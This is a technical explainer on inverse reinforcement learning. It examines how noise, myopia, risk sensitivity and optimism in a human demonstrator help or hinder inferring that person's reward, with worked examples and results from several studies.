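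Even so, the rational demonstrator was not the best one. Every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave the learner a lower log loss. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that biased behaviour varied more with the reward. (Prospect bias, which changes the rewards but not how the person plans with them, did not have this effect.)

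The Boltzmann setting is fairly mild. At β = 10, a person choosing between two actions takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1 less, but almost never if it is worth 1 less. Almost all the mistakes are therefore in close decisions.

### Why total greed reveals nothing

Some settings were useless, one group of them because of how the random problems define reward. The reward for a step depends only on the state the person is leaving, so both actions in a state bring the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead.

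A person who cares only about the next reward has no reason to prefer either action. For example, in a state worth 3, one action might usually lead to a state worth 4 and the other to a state worth 0. Both actions earn 3 now, so the greedy person sees a tie, and would still see one if the 4 were a 1 or the 3 were a 2. Their policy is the same under all 64 rewards, so it provides 0 bits of information about the reward, however long the learner watches. The learner's log loss stays at its initial value, which is 4.16 if the rewards were equally likely at the start.

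A discount factor of 0, a horizon of one step and the extremal planner with α = 0 all produce this same greedy person. The result is due more to these problems than to greed. If the reward also depended on the action, as it does at the office door, a greedy person's choice would at least show which immediate reward they preferred. In the random problems, a person who looks one step further compares 4 with 0 directly, so their choice depends on θ.

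The illusion of control has a similar limiting case. As n approaches 0, two actions that can lead to the same set of states come to look identical, because the person ignores the odds that distinguish them. At n = 0.1, the odds the person perceives are nearly uniform but still differ between the actions, so the person still has a reason to prefer one.

### Best settings and real people

The ranking compares each bias at its best setting, but many other settings made inference worse than it was with the rational demonstrator. Picking the best setting after seeing the results also favors the biased demonstrators, because each bias has many settings to pick from and the rational demonstrator has only one version. With 20 problems, some of the margin may be luck. The experiment therefore supports the claim that most of these types of bias can help inference in ordinary random problems at some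 setting. It doesn't support the claim that a typically biased person's reward will be easier to infer than a rational person's, since an observer can't choose the setting of the person they are watching.

The runner-up, the illusion of control, helped the learner most at n = 0.1, which is the reverse of the bias that psychologists describe. A person with an illusion of control has n above 1 because they treat likely outcomes as nearly certain. At n = 0.1, the simulated person believes that their actions hardly influence what happens. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that real overconfidence about control would help.

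The optimism result is consistent with the direction of a real human bias, because people tend to overestimate their chances of good outcomes. With ω = 3.16, if one outcome is worth 1 more than another, the simulated person inflates the relative odds of the better outcome by a factor of about 24. At the bridge, with θ = 2, they would judge an 80 per cent chance of getting across to be 99.9 per cent. Whether anyone is that optimistic depends on what a reward of 1 represents, and in a random problem it has no particular meaning.

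In the same random problems, a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality lost far more than the best bias ever gained.

### The frozen lake

Chan and colleagues repeated the test in a setting that looks more like a task, adapted from Frozen Lake, a small game in OpenAI's Gym collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The person stands on a 5 by 5 grid of ice cells, holes and two reward cells. They can start on any ice cell and try to move up, down, left or right. The ice is slippery, so 20 per cent of the time they slide at a right angle to their intended direction. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. Reaching a reward cell gives 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the cell and on θ, so there are 25 possible combinations of rewards. Either event sends the person back to the start.

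If slides to either side are equally likely, a step along the edge of a hole carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10. That is an expected loss of 1, and no prize on the grid is worth more than 4. A rational person therefore keeps clear of the hole under many different rewards, and this caution makes it hard to tell what they were heading for.

The results resembled those from the random problems, but over a narrower range of settings. Noise again helped the learner distinguish rewards that lead to the same rational policy. For example, the rational policy is the same whether both prizes are worth 1 or both are worth 4, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 100 makes fewer mistakes when the prizes are worth more, so the frequency of mistakes helps the learner tell the two cases apart. Mistakes still occur at β = 100 because, when two actions differ in value by 0.01, the person chooses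 the better one only about 2.7 times as often as the other. The behavior of myopic and optimistic people revealed other differences between rewards on the same grid. The reward of a simulated driver merging into traffic was also easier to infer when the driver planned only a short way ahead.

Giles and Chan's experiments suggest that the benefit of noise depends on the problem. In a similar frozen lake with one hole and the same 25 rewards, they found less mutual information between the reward and the trajectories the learner saw when a Boltzmann-rational person had β = 2 than when β = 10. They also tested random problems with 3 to 6 states and 2 actions, watching each person for 200 trajectories. There, noisier people generally conveyed more over all 200 trajectories, although they conveyed less in any one. Giles and Chan's explanation is that someone who nearly always takes the best route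 shows clearly which route that is, but the learner still knows little about the rewards along the others after many repetitions.

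## Myopia

A short-sighted person may always choose the action they judge best while ignoring part of the future, so their mistakes need not be random. This short-sightedness can make their behaviour more informative about some rewards and completely uninformative about others.

### Three ways to neglect the future

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a person puts on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, write the main forms of myopia this way:

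- exponential discounting: d(t) = γᵗ
- a cut-off horizon: d(t) = 1 up to some delay n, and 0 after that
- hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.7 | Cut-off after five steps (n = 4) | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 |

Exponential discounting with γ = 0.7 takes 30 per cent off a reward's value for every step of waiting. Hyperbolic discounting takes half off for the first step but only 9 per cent for the tenth. A person with a cut-off horizon doesn't mind waiting, as long as the reward arrives before the cut-off.

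The three people also differ in whether they stick to a plan. Suppose each can have 10 at some date or 15 one step later. When the 10 is due now, the exponential person values the 15 at 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so they prefer to wait, and they prefer it just as strongly when both rewards are far off. The hyperbolic person plans to wait when the 10 is ten steps away, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. When the 10 is due, they take it, because the 15 is then worth only 7.5. The cut-off person changes their mind in the opposite direction. When the 10 is four steps away and the 15 is five, they want the 10, because the 15 is beyond their horizon. One step later, they want the 15, because both are within it.

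A discount function is temporally consistent if the passing of time alone never reverses a preference. Only exponential discounting has this property. Skalse and Abate credit this result to Robert Strotz (1955) and to a later proof by Lattimore and Hutter. People in experiments reverse their preferences in the way hyperbolic discounting predicts, which is one reason behavioural scientists favour the hyperbolic model.

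Chan and colleagues simulated a hyperbolic planner whose update computes the value of each state from the value of the next one. The simulated person therefore does in a later state what they planned to do there, at least while immediate rewards stay below 1/k. The results for this planner are therefore weak evidence about people who abandon their plans. The update also discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones. With k = 0.1, the first step of waiting reduces the value of a reward of 2 by 17 per cent and a reward of 20 by 67 per cent.

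### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate use a small example to show what such people might do. Someone at home can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or stay in, for a reward of 0. At the gym, they can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home, for a reward of 0. Exercising brings benefits worth 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

From home, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats staying in. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home beats it. There is no single answer to what the best policy is for this person, and Skalse and Abate define three:

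- A resolute person sticks to the preferences they had at the start. They buy the membership and exercise.
- A naïve person makes the best plan from where they stand and takes its first step, without noticing that they may not follow the rest. They buy the membership and go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees what they will do later and plans around it. They know they would not exercise, so they don't buy the membership.

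With exponential discounting, the three definitions coincide. Whatever their γ, an exponential discounter never buys this membership and then skips the exercise, because the membership is worth buying only if they will still find exercise worthwhile once they are at the gym.

Suppose a learner knows every number except the value of the benefits. A resolute person buys and exercises if the benefits are worth more than 27, and otherwise stays in. A sophisticated person does the same with a threshold of 32. A naïve person buys if the benefits are worth more than 27 but exercises only if they are worth more than 32, so an unused membership places the value between the two. The naïve person wastes money in that case, but their behavior lets the learner place the value in one of three ranges instead of two. The learner has to know that the person is naïve, because otherwise it can't tell whether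 someone who stays in has a threshold of 27 or 32.

A resolute person can behave differently in the same state, depending on when they reach it. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person chooses between getting 2 at once and 3 one step later. Someone who starts at this choice takes the 2, because the delay reduces the value of the 3 to 3/2. A resolute person who reaches it after two steps still judges from the starting point, where the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4, and so waits for the 3. These choices would look inconsistent to a learner that records only the state and the action, but a learner that also records the time can treat them as two different tests of the same pair of rewards.

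Sophisticated people may have to act at random even though they make no mistakes. Suppose a person can leave for a reward of 100 that arrives 29 steps later, or stay, which gives a reward of 1 now and almost certainly the same choice again two steps later. Leaving is worth 3.33. If they expect to stay every time, staying is worth about 3.01, so they should leave. If they expect to leave next time, staying now is worth about 4.13, so they should stay. Each expectation gives them reason to do the opposite, and Skalse and Abate show that every sophisticated policy here involves chance. A learner could easily mistake this randomness for Boltzmann noise.

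### A prize out of range

The frozen lake is the clearest example of myopia helping the learner. Chan and colleagues compared the policies for two grids: (4, 1), where one prize is worth 4 and the other 1, and (4, 0), where the second prize is worth nothing. In both grids, a rational person goes around the hole towards the 4 wherever they start, so watching them can't show whether the second prize has any value.

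The prize worth 4 normally outweighs the other prize, but in some cells the detour to the 4 is too long for a person who plans only five steps ahead to take into account. The other prize is close to those cells, and the person goes for it if it is worth 1 and not if it is worth 0.

A short planning horizon gives the learner more information about nearby rewards but less about distant ones. In a cell where only the small prize is within five steps, the person would act the same way if the distant prize were worth 3 instead of 4, or nothing. Whether a short horizon helps overall depends on the layout and on which rewards are in doubt. On the frozen lake, the person may start from any ice cell, so the learner gets information about what lies near each one.

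### A driver merging into traffic

Chan and colleagues extended the idea to a simulated car in 2021. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane while keeping a forward speed of 1.2, but two cars in that lane are travelling at a constant 0.8. The reward is a weighted sum of the car's distance from the middle of each lane, a penalty for coming close to other cars, and a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the car's speed and 1.2. The weight of the speed penalty could be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and the other weights stayed the same.

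At every step the driver works out the best sequence of 3, 5 or 7 actions, carries out the first and plans again. This makes the driver naïve in Skalse and Abate's sense. Each step of the simulation lasts a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon looks only 0.7 seconds ahead. Exact planning is not feasible in this setting, so that driver stands in for the rational one. The learner is given the driver's horizon.

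| | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (nats) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

The first two rows come from Bayesian inference over the four rewards. The learner started with an uncertainty of ln 4 = 1.386 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It resolved about half of that uncertainty from the driver with a horizon of 3, and practically none from the driver with a horizon of 7.

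The drivers showed only two recognisably different behaviours, merging between the two cars and leaving the road to overtake the car in front. With a horizon of 7, they merged under all four rewards. With a horizon of 3 or 5, they left the road if the weight on speed was high enough and merged otherwise.

This accounts for nearly all of the information. Seeing the manoeuvre yields ln 2 = 0.693 nats if four equally likely rewards are split two and two between the manoeuvres, and 0.562 nats if they are split one and three. The measured gains for horizons of 3 and 5, respectively, match these values to within a few thousandths. The advantage of myopia in this experiment therefore comes from one switch between two manoeuvres, and its size depends on where the switch falls among four weights that the experimenters picked. With four very small weights, every driver would presumably have merged,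 and the short-sighted ones would have revealed no more than the others. The experiment confirms that the mechanism seen on the frozen lake can operate in a continuous world, but gives little idea of how often this would happen.

The last two rows come from continuous inverse optimal control, a method by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun that returns a single best estimate of the weights. The true weight on speed was always 1 in these rows. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of the estimated weights match the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. Normalised return measures how well a car does when it drives by the estimated weights, scaled so that the best possible trajectory scores 1 and driving straight at constant speed scores 0.

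The estimate from the horizon of 7 had the least accurate weights and produced the worst driving. But the estimate from the horizon of 5 produced better driving than the estimate from the horizon of 3, even though its weights were less accurate. Driving with the poor weights from the horizon of 7 still earned 0.856, so in this scene quite different weights lead to similar driving.

The method searches for a good estimate by small improvements and can get stuck, so Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights. The similarity of 0.999 is less impressive because the search began at 1. The comparison does show that the short-sighted driver's behaviour kept the estimate near the true weights, while the estimate drifted away from them with the other driver's behaviour. The experiment did not test whether a learner that started from other weights would have found the true ones.

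### Liking a meal or putting it off

The case against myopia starts from the lunch problem, with the reward of the kiosk's sandwich now unknown as well. Call it K. The person discounts by 0.5 a step, and the learner knows this. It also knows that β = 1, and it has watched for long enough to know that the person crosses the bridge 73 per cent of the time. This means that crossing is worth 1 more to them than the kiosk:

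0.5 × θ − K = 1.

One solution is K = 1 and θ = 4, which means the person likes both meals but likes the restaurant's much more. Another is K = −3 and θ = −4, which means the person dislikes both meals, especially the restaurant's, but has to eat somewhere. In that case, they cross the bridge because it delays the unpleasant meal by a step.

Now suppose the learner chooses for the person using the task's own discount factor of 0.9. If the person likes the food, crossing is worth 3.6 and the kiosk 1, so the learner should cross. If the person dislikes the food, crossing is worth −3.6 and the kiosk −3, so it should go to the kiosk. The two people behave identically, so even with a perfect model of how they discount, the learner can't determine which choice is right.

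Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their proof uses a task in which one action ends the task immediately and another leads through a chain of states with no further choices. Whatever the original reward, adding x to the reward for ending immediately and x / d₁(t) to the reward t steps down the chain improves both options by exactly x for a person with discount function d₁. Their behaviour therefore stays the same, including any noise. Under a different discount function d₂, the chain improves by x × d₂(t) / d₁(t), which is not x if the two functions differ at delay t. A sufficiently large positive or negative x can therefore reverse which option is best for someone who discounts exponentially.

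That argument needs a specially built task, but a second theorem covers almost any task. It requires only that some action affect the chance of reaching some state from which the task continues. If the observed person and the intended policy put different weights on a reward one step away, for every reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different best policy. The theorem holds for resolute, naïve and sophisticated people when their choices are modelled with Boltzmann noise.

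A learner that uses the same exponential discount factor as the person it watches is safe from such rivals as long as the environment stays the same. A learner that watches a short-sighted person and then acts far-sightedly for them loses this protection, even if the environment never changes. The loss is hard to avoid when the person discounts hyperbolically, because an exponential discount factor that matches the hyperbolic curve at one step of delay can't also match it at two.

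The theorems apply only to tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum. They also guarantee only that a rival reward exists, not that it is likely. A learner with a prior belief that people seldom dislike every option would give K = −3 and θ = −4 a low probability, and would usually be right to cross.

### Short lists of rewards

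The theorems and the simulations are compatible because they consider different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function that the task's states and actions permit. Chan and colleagues give the learner a short list of candidates, with 64 rewards in the random problems, 25 in the frozen lake task and four in the car task. The learner can mistake another reward for the true one only if that reward is on the list.

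In the earlier lunch examples, every candidate reward set the sandwich's value at K = 1. This excludes the person who dislikes both meals, and means that a person who discounts by 0.5 and crosses 73 per cent of the time must have θ = 4. In the car example, all the candidate rewards had the same weights for lanes and collisions, which excluded the possibility that the driver who left the road enjoyed driving on grass.

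Myopia can help a learner choose between a few rewards whose form it already knows, but it can prevent a learner without that knowledge from finding the right policy. How useful the positive results are in practice depends on how much we can justifiably assume about the form of a real person's reward, and nobody has a list of 64 candidates that is sure to contain that reward.

### The greedy student

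Short lists do not always help the learner. In the random problems, a greedy person's behaviour revealed nothing because both actions in a state gave the same reward. It can also reveal nothing when the rewards differ. Suppose a student can spend Thursday evening watching a film, with a reward of 1, or revising, with a reward of 0. On Friday the student takes a test and has no decision to make. Friday's reward is 0 after the film and θ after revision, where θ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The weekend follows, with a reward of 0. The four states are Thursday, Friday after the film, Friday after revision, and the weekend.

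A greedy student compares immediate rewards of 1 and 0 and watches the film whatever θ is, so the learner gets none of the 2 bits of information about θ. Noise doesn't change this, because θ still doesn't enter the student's calculation. At β = 1, a greedy Boltzmann-rational student watches the film 73 per cent of the time for every value of θ.

The more patient the student is (the higher γ is), the more θ affects their choice. Without noise, a student with γ = 0.9 revises if θ is 2 or 3, which gives the learner 1 bit of information about θ. With γ = 0.4, the student revises only if θ is 3, and the learner gets 0.81 bits. Below γ = 1/3, the student never revises, so the learner gets no information about θ.

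If choices are noisy, any γ above zero is enough in principle to infer θ, because each θ then leads to a slightly different rate of revising. But the effect of θ on the odds shrinks with γ, and the number of observations needed grows as the inverse square of that effect. A learner would need roughly a hundred times as many Thursdays at γ = 0.09 as at γ = 0.9.

### The same reward under two discount factors

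Myopia becomes useful again if the learner can watch two people who want the same things and differ in their patience. In the lunch problem, suppose a colleague with the same tastes discounts by 0.9. If the two of them like the food (K = 1, θ = 4), the colleague values crossing at 2.6 more than the kiosk and crosses 93 per cent of the time. If they dislike it (K = −3, θ = −4), the colleague values crossing at 0.6 less and crosses 35 per cent of the time. One policy gave the learner a single equation with two unknowns, and the colleague supplies the other:

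0.5 × θ − K = 1
0.9 × θ − K = 2.6.

Subtracting gives 0.4 × θ = 1.6, so θ = 4 and K = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for exponential discounters who get a bonus for acting unpredictably. They first show that a policy π fits the reward

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for any function V whatever, and that V is then the value function that goes with that reward. This is the ambiguity of potential shaping again, which Kang traces to work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. The trouble is that a choice mixes what an action pays now with where it leads, and a single policy can't separate the two.

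Observing a second person with the same reward but a different discount factor can narrow the possible rewards. The formula must give the same reward for both people in every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k linear equations for the 2n unknown state values. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. In one standard family of continuous problems, where the reward is quadratic and actions shift the state linearly with normally distributed noise, any two different discount factors are enough.

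Cao and colleagues tested reward inference in 2021 on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to one person's policy, with discount factor γ = 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards were wrong, even though they reproduced the policy almost perfectly. When the researchers added a second person's policy, with γ = 0.25, all six attempts recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. One would expect the second person to be among the least useful demonstrators, since they give a reward five steps away about a thousandth of its weight.

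The earlier condition on the actions was hard to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with one that a computer can test. The test applies to two people who face the same environment with different discount factors. Each action's transition probabilities form a table, and the computer subtracts every other table from the first and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. This means the stack contains n − 1 independent pieces of information about how actions affect the next state. A simulated grid of 100 squares passed the test.

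The student's problem fails this condition because its rank is 1, not the required 3. The rank is low because the student's choice of action affects what comes next only on Thursday. Observing a greedy student and a patient one with the same reward function would show how the film compares with revising and how one kind of Friday compares with the other. It would not show how good Fridays are in general, because every student gets a Friday whatever they do on Thursday.

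Rolland and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for anything that changes regardless of what people do, such as the weather. Adding 5 to the reward of every dry day doesn't change anyone's decisions, however patient they are, so no number of demonstrators can reveal the whole reward.

Even so, the learner may not need the whole reward. In the student's problem, how rewarding Fridays are overall doesn't affect what to do on Thursday, so the choices of the greedy student and the patient one together determine the best choice for every other discount factor too. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works whenever there is some action that can be taken before or after any other without changing where the two lead. Skalse and Abate show that one discount function alone is not enough to infer the best choices for others.

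Knowing the form of the reward helps here as well. In one simulation, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts up and down on its own. Observing two firms that faced different amounts of drift was not enough to identify the full reward. Adding the information that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment made it exactly identifiable.

Observing one person as a deadline approaches can replace observing a second person. Someone with a fixed end date plans over fewer steps as it nears, so their behaviour at different times reflects the same reward under different horizons. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result for tasks without chance, give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant. In a task without chance, these conditions are sufficient if the person can stay in the starting state, every other state is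 at most m steps away, and the deadline is at least m + 1 steps away. The learner must know the value of the final state, and the reward must not change over time. The short-sighted people in Chan and colleagues' simulations don't provide this variation, because they always plan the same number of steps ahead and their policy stays the same.

All of this assumes the learner knows both discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, doubt that it usually would. In their example, intensive care doctors may share the goal of a patient's recovery but differ in how soon they try to take the patient off a ventilator. The learner would have no record of each doctor's discount factor.

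They prove that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits the observed policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. In the lunch problem, a learner that assumes the first person's factor is 0.6 instead of 0.5 infers θ = 5.33 and K = 2.2. These values fit both people perfectly, so the learner can't detect its mistake from the data. With more than two demonstrators, Yao and colleagues found in simulations that only a narrow range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the learner could often detect a wrong guess from the demonstrators' behaviour.

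## Risk sensitivity and optimism

Risk sensitivity changes how much an uncertain reward counts, much as myopia changes how much a delayed one does. The term covers two things. A person may value each additional unit of reward less, so that 20 is worth less than twice as much to them as 10. Or they may value rewards in proportion to their size but act as if the odds were different from what they are. Either can make someone refuse a bet that pays well on average. But the two lead to different choices on other bets, so a learner that mistakes one for the other will mispredict some of the person's later choices.

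### Curved values and distorted odds

A utility function U describes a person's attitude to risk. The person chooses the option with the highest average U(x), where x is the outcome, instead of the highest average x. They are risk-averse if U flattens as x grows, risk-seeking if it steepens and risk-neutral if it is a straight line. A common choice is exponential utility, U(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), where a controls how risk-averse the person is.

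In prospect theory, as set out in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017), people measure gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and value each by raising its size to a power. Experiments on one-off choices usually put that power between 0 and 1, which makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. A separate rule describes how people distort probabilities.

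People who distort the odds can behave in ways that no utility function explains. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. If drawing a red ball wins 10 dollars, most people prefer to draw from the first urn, as if the second had fewer than 50 red balls. If black wins instead, they still prefer the first, as if the second had fewer than 50 black ones. The only outcomes are 10 dollars and nothing, so changing the shape of the utility function can't change which urn is better.

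Singh and colleagues therefore use coherent risk measures, under which a person acts as if several sets of odds were possible and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Someone who allows for anything from 30 to 70 red balls in the second urn acts as if a bet on it had a 30 per cent chance of success, whichever colour wins. One coherent risk measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent.

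### A sure 1 or an even chance of θ

Suppose a person can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble on a 50 per cent chance of θ, with nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral person gambles when θ is above 2. A person with exponential utility and a = 0.5 gambles when

0.5 × (1 − exp(−0.5θ)) > 1 − exp(−0.5),

which means when θ is above about 3.09.

If θ is either 2.5 or 4, the risk-neutral person gambles in both cases, so the learner can't tell which value is correct. The risk-averse person gambles only at 4, so one choice is enough to identify θ. If θ is either 1.5 or 2.5, the risk-averse person refuses in both cases, while the risk-neutral person gambles only at 2.5, so the learner can identify θ only from the risk-neutral person's choice. As in the lunch problem, moving the switching point helps only if it ends up between the two possible rewards.

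A learner that wrongly assumes risk neutrality infers from a refusal at θ = 2.5 that θ is below 2. If it then varied the odds until the person was indifferent, it would settle on θ = 1.81, because U(2.5) is 1.81 times U(1). With this estimate, the learner correctly predicts the person's choice in every gamble between single prizes of 0, 1 and θ, but the estimate fails when rewards add up. The person chooses a certain reward of 2.5 over two certain rewards of 1, whereas the learner would choose the two rewards of 1 for them because it values the larger prize at only 1.81.

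A person with a straight utility function who treats a 50 per cent chance as 32 per cent also switches at 3.09. So does someone who averages the worst 74 per cent of outcomes. The first gamble can't distinguish these people from the one with exponential utility, but changing the stakes can:

| Sure reward | Risk-neutral person gambles above | Exponential utility, a = 0.5 | 50 per cent treated as 32 per cent |
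|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 4 | never | 6.18 |

The person with distorted odds always wants about 3.1 times the sure reward to gamble. The person with exponential utility is almost neutral about small stakes, yet won't give up a sure 2 for an even chance of any amount, however large. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of result as evidence against using utility functions to describe people. They cite Matthew Rabin's theorem that even slight risk aversion over moderate amounts implies unrealistically strong aversion over large ones. If a is above 0.69, this second person refuses even the first gamble whatever θ is, so a learner can't infer anything about θ from that choice.

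### Optimism on the frozen lake

The optimists and pessimists simulated by Chan and colleagues distort the odds of an outcome according to how good it is, by a factor of exp(ω × its value). Exponential utility turns out to contain the same distortion. A formula that Ratliff and Mazumdar give for risk can be rewritten to show what sure amount a gamble is worth to a person with exponential utility:

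min over P′ of [average outcome under P′ + (1/a) × D(P′, P)].

P stands for the true odds, P′ for any other odds, and D for relative entropy, which measures how far P′ is from P. The minimum is reached when P′ matches the odds that a pessimist with ω = −a believes in. Under those odds, the gamble with θ = 3.09 has an 18 per cent chance of winning and an average outcome of 0.54. The second term adds 0.46, so the gamble is worth exactly as much as the sure 1.

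The simulated pessimist uses the distorted odds without the second term. With ω = −0.5, this person never values the gamble above 0.56 and so refuses it for every θ. An optimist with ω = 0.5 gambles when θ is above 1.48. An observer can therefore use the optimist's choice to tell a θ of 1.2 from one of 1.8, but not 1.5 from 2.5. The reverse is true of a risk-neutral person's choice.

On the frozen lake, optimism helped reward inference by making a person's moves near a hole depend on which prize was larger. Chan and colleagues compared grids with prizes of (4, 1) and (1, 4). In cells beside a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole in both grids. An optimist with ω = 3.16 takes the chance and heads for the larger prize, going up in the first grid and down in the second.

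Falling into the hole gives a reward of −10, so reaching a prize of 4 is 14 better, and the optimist inflates the relative odds of the prize by a factor of exp(3.16 × 14), or about 10¹⁹. The hole therefore stops mattering to the optimist, who chooses where to go based on the prizes, without the caution that hides a rational person's aim. This advantage applies only near the hole, because in safer cells a rational person would presumably head for the larger prize too.

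More optimism is not always better. The ice sometimes carries people sideways, so someone who tries to go left may slide up. An extreme optimist is certain the best possible result will happen, so they see trying to go left and trying to go up as equally sure ways of getting up. Their choice between the two then depends on how they break ties.

### Why prospect bias may not have helped

In the random problems, prospect bias was the only type of bias that never gave the learner a lower log loss than the rational demonstrator did. Chan and colleagues don't explain why, so the explanation below is a suggestion based on their experimental setup.

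Their version of prospect bias has the curve but not the warped probabilities, and its reference point is always 0. As they note, applying the curve to each reward is equivalent to giving a rational person different rewards. The logarithm reduces the ratios between those rewards. In the random problems, three of the ten states could carry a reward, and each reward had four possible values. If the values were 0, 1, 2 and 3, the biased person would act as if they were 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, and the largest ratio between two non-zero rewards would fall from 3 to 2.

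Suppose a rational person in one of these problems heads for the first rewarded state only if it is worth more than 2.5 times as much as the second. Their choice then shows whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 2 and 1. The biased person never sees a ratio above 2, so they make the same choice in both cases. In terms of the gamble, the curve moves the switching point out of the range of plausible rewards. A curve that spread the rewards further apart would test this explanation, but the experiment included only the logarithm.

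The comparison may also have put prospect bias at a disadvantage. Its constant c changes only the weight of losses, and Chan and colleagues do not report whether any of the random problems had negative rewards. If none did, the simulated person behaved the same way at every value of c, while the best result for each of the other biases came from many different settings.

A third possibility, which can be at most part of the explanation, is that the curve does not help the learner infer the scale of the rewards, which it also can't infer from a rational person's behaviour. Someone with prospect bias behaves the same way with rewards of (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), because the second set is still a multiple of the first after the logarithm. Boltzmann noise and optimism do make behaviour depend on scale, but the illusion of control does not, and it still helped the learner.

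### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues studied real people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten participants had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front randomly carried on, sped up or slowed down (30 per cent probability each) or changed lane (10 per cent). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for a minute to provide data for fitting the models and another minute to provide data for testing them.

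The researchers fitted two models to each driver. Both estimated the driver's weights on six features, such as being too close to the car in front or too far behind it, and allowed for Boltzmann noise. The risk-neutral model assumed drivers used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model also estimated the set of probabilities each driver acted on, and assumed the driver prepared for the worst of them.

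The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers, with errors 2.6 to 22.0 per cent smaller and 10.6 per cent smaller on average. For forward speed, the change ranged from 0.3 per cent worse to 23.1 per cent better. The largest gains came from the most cautious drivers:

- One driver stayed about six car lengths back. The fitted model had this person acting as if the chance of the front car slowing down were between 50 and 85 per cent, when it was really 30. This driver accounts for both of the largest improvements.
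- Another acted as if slowing down were very unlikely but was unsure how often the front car would speed up, and often braked early. The errors in distance fell by 13.3 per cent.
- A third stayed about three car lengths back and showed no clear distortion. The two models did about equally well.

For the first driver, the feature weights were similar in the two models, so nearly all of the improvement came from the distorted probabilities. For the second driver, the weights also differed. The weight on falling too far behind was 0.23 in the risk-neutral model, against 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model, and the weight on being too close was 0.19, against 0.07. The risk-neutral model therefore represented the driver's caution as a preference for distance, which is the same mistake the learner makes in the gamble when it takes a refusal to mean a small prize.

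The test used new data, so the gains aren't simply the result of a more flexible model fitting the same minute better. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted driving, and nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so better predictions don't prove that 0.64 is closer than 0.23 to what the second driver wanted. The distorted probabilities may also come from drivers misjudging, after a minute or two of practice, how often the car slowed down. The model would describe that mistake and aversion to risk in the same way.

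The data were also limited, and Singh and colleagues attribute some of the poor predictions for the first driver to overfitting, although these came when the cars were far apart. At one point when the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model gave an 89 per cent probability that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral model made widely spread predictions, including paths that closed the gap.

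### What one environment reveals about a utility function

Even a learner that already knows the reward may be unable to work out a person's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for a utility function applied to the total reward a person collects during a task. If nothing in the task is uncertain, the function makes no difference, because the largest total also has the highest utility. Behaviour then reveals nothing about attitude to risk. (The prospect curve in the simulations applies to each reward separately, so it can change choices even when everything is certain.)

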